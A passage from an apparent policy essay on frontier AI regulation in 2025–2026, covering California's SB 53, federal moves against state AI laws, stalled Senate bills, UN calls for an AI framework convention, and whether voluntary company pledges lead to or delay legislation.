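*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach. Legislating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, so that the state can check their claims and legislators can write better rules later. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence and checking it. The most serious known incident of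 2026 did not have to be reported, and Ziosi concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about such cases.

### Washington against the states

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on replacing them. After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, but the order leaves companies unsure how long the laws will last.

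A Senate draft bill from September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws and, in exchange, placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under a duty of care, a company that failed to take reasonable precautions would be at fault even if it had fully followed its own framework. This duty would have been much stricter for frontier developers than SB 53.

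Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

Five days earlier, Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz had introduced their own bill. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The bill would reportedly also give officials access to new models 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under the voluntary system in Trump's June 2026 order.

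A Republican objection blocked Warner's bill, reportedly on the same day that six companies signed the White House accord. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing it. The timing is striking, but it is weak evidence that the accord stopped the bill. The Senate can pass a bill this quickly only if no senator objects, and few bills on a contested subject would pass that way within a week of their introduction, with or without an accord.

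### The calls for a treaty

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and warned that AI's development could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and almost every frontier developer has its headquarters or main laboratories in one of those four countries. The signatories therefore have little power to send inspectors into those laboratories.

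Governments could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU does. Germany was among the signatories and France was not, although the AI Act applies equally in both. Two months later, France's president launched the voluntary Paris Call instead.

Two company leaders publicly supported international rules. At a UN meeting on 23 September, Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both had a reason to prefer rules that also bind their competitors, and they risked little by asking for a treaty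 that is years away at best.

Three days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He argued that it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions that set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also suggested common testing standards and perhaps a new international body (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

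In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and regular meetings, then negotiate specific limits in later agreements called protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no chemical limits, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The 1992 climate convention has been much slower to produce results. An AI convention could start with a shared definition of a serious incident, which would require little from any country, and add compulsory tests once governments agreed on how to run them. The convention would not bind countries that refused to join, including any that host frontier developers.

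### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

The history of safety frameworks supports the view that pledges prepare the way for law. METR proposed frameworks in 2023, the Seoul pledge and the EU code followed, and California made them a legal duty in September 2025. By then, legislators could read a dozen examples, and companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing and following such frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

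Legislators acted on only some of what the pledges had shown. Under the pledges, companies chose vague thresholds and kept outside checks optional. The European code corrected part of this, but California mostly made the existing practice compulsory. The bills that followed SB 1047 put more weight on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. Companies had already promised transparency, so the pledges may have made it easier to pass a law but harder to pass one that demanded much more.

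The best-documented attempt to use promises in place of law was in Europe. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the AI Act rely on codes of conduct for the underlying models, initially without penalties. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act included binding duties. The EU included frontier models in its law even though companies had made their White House commitments four months before the proposal and the Bletchley summit had just ended.

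The evidence that pledges delay legislation is more suggestive in the United States, where Congress has still passed no safety law for frontier models. But the administration had opposed such laws since taking office, and the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the 2026 accord. The accord probably gave opponents of legislation a better argument without changing many of their minds. Federal attempts to override state laws are a more direct threat, since they could remove existing duties and leave only the voluntary promises.

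A government's intentions seem to matter more than the pledge itself. The EU was already writing its law when the companies made their promises, and it used their work to fill in the details. The Trump administration did not want a law and treated the promises as sufficient. The same kind of pledge can therefore inform a law or substitute for one, so its effect can't be judged from its text alone.

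The American position may now change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. Trump could still veto a bill they passed. The new Congress meets in January 2027, the month of the accord's last announced deadlines. If its members want to turn the accord into law, they will need to know what the external auditors were hired to check and what the auditors found. The six companies have not promised to publish either, so Congress may have to subpoena the information.
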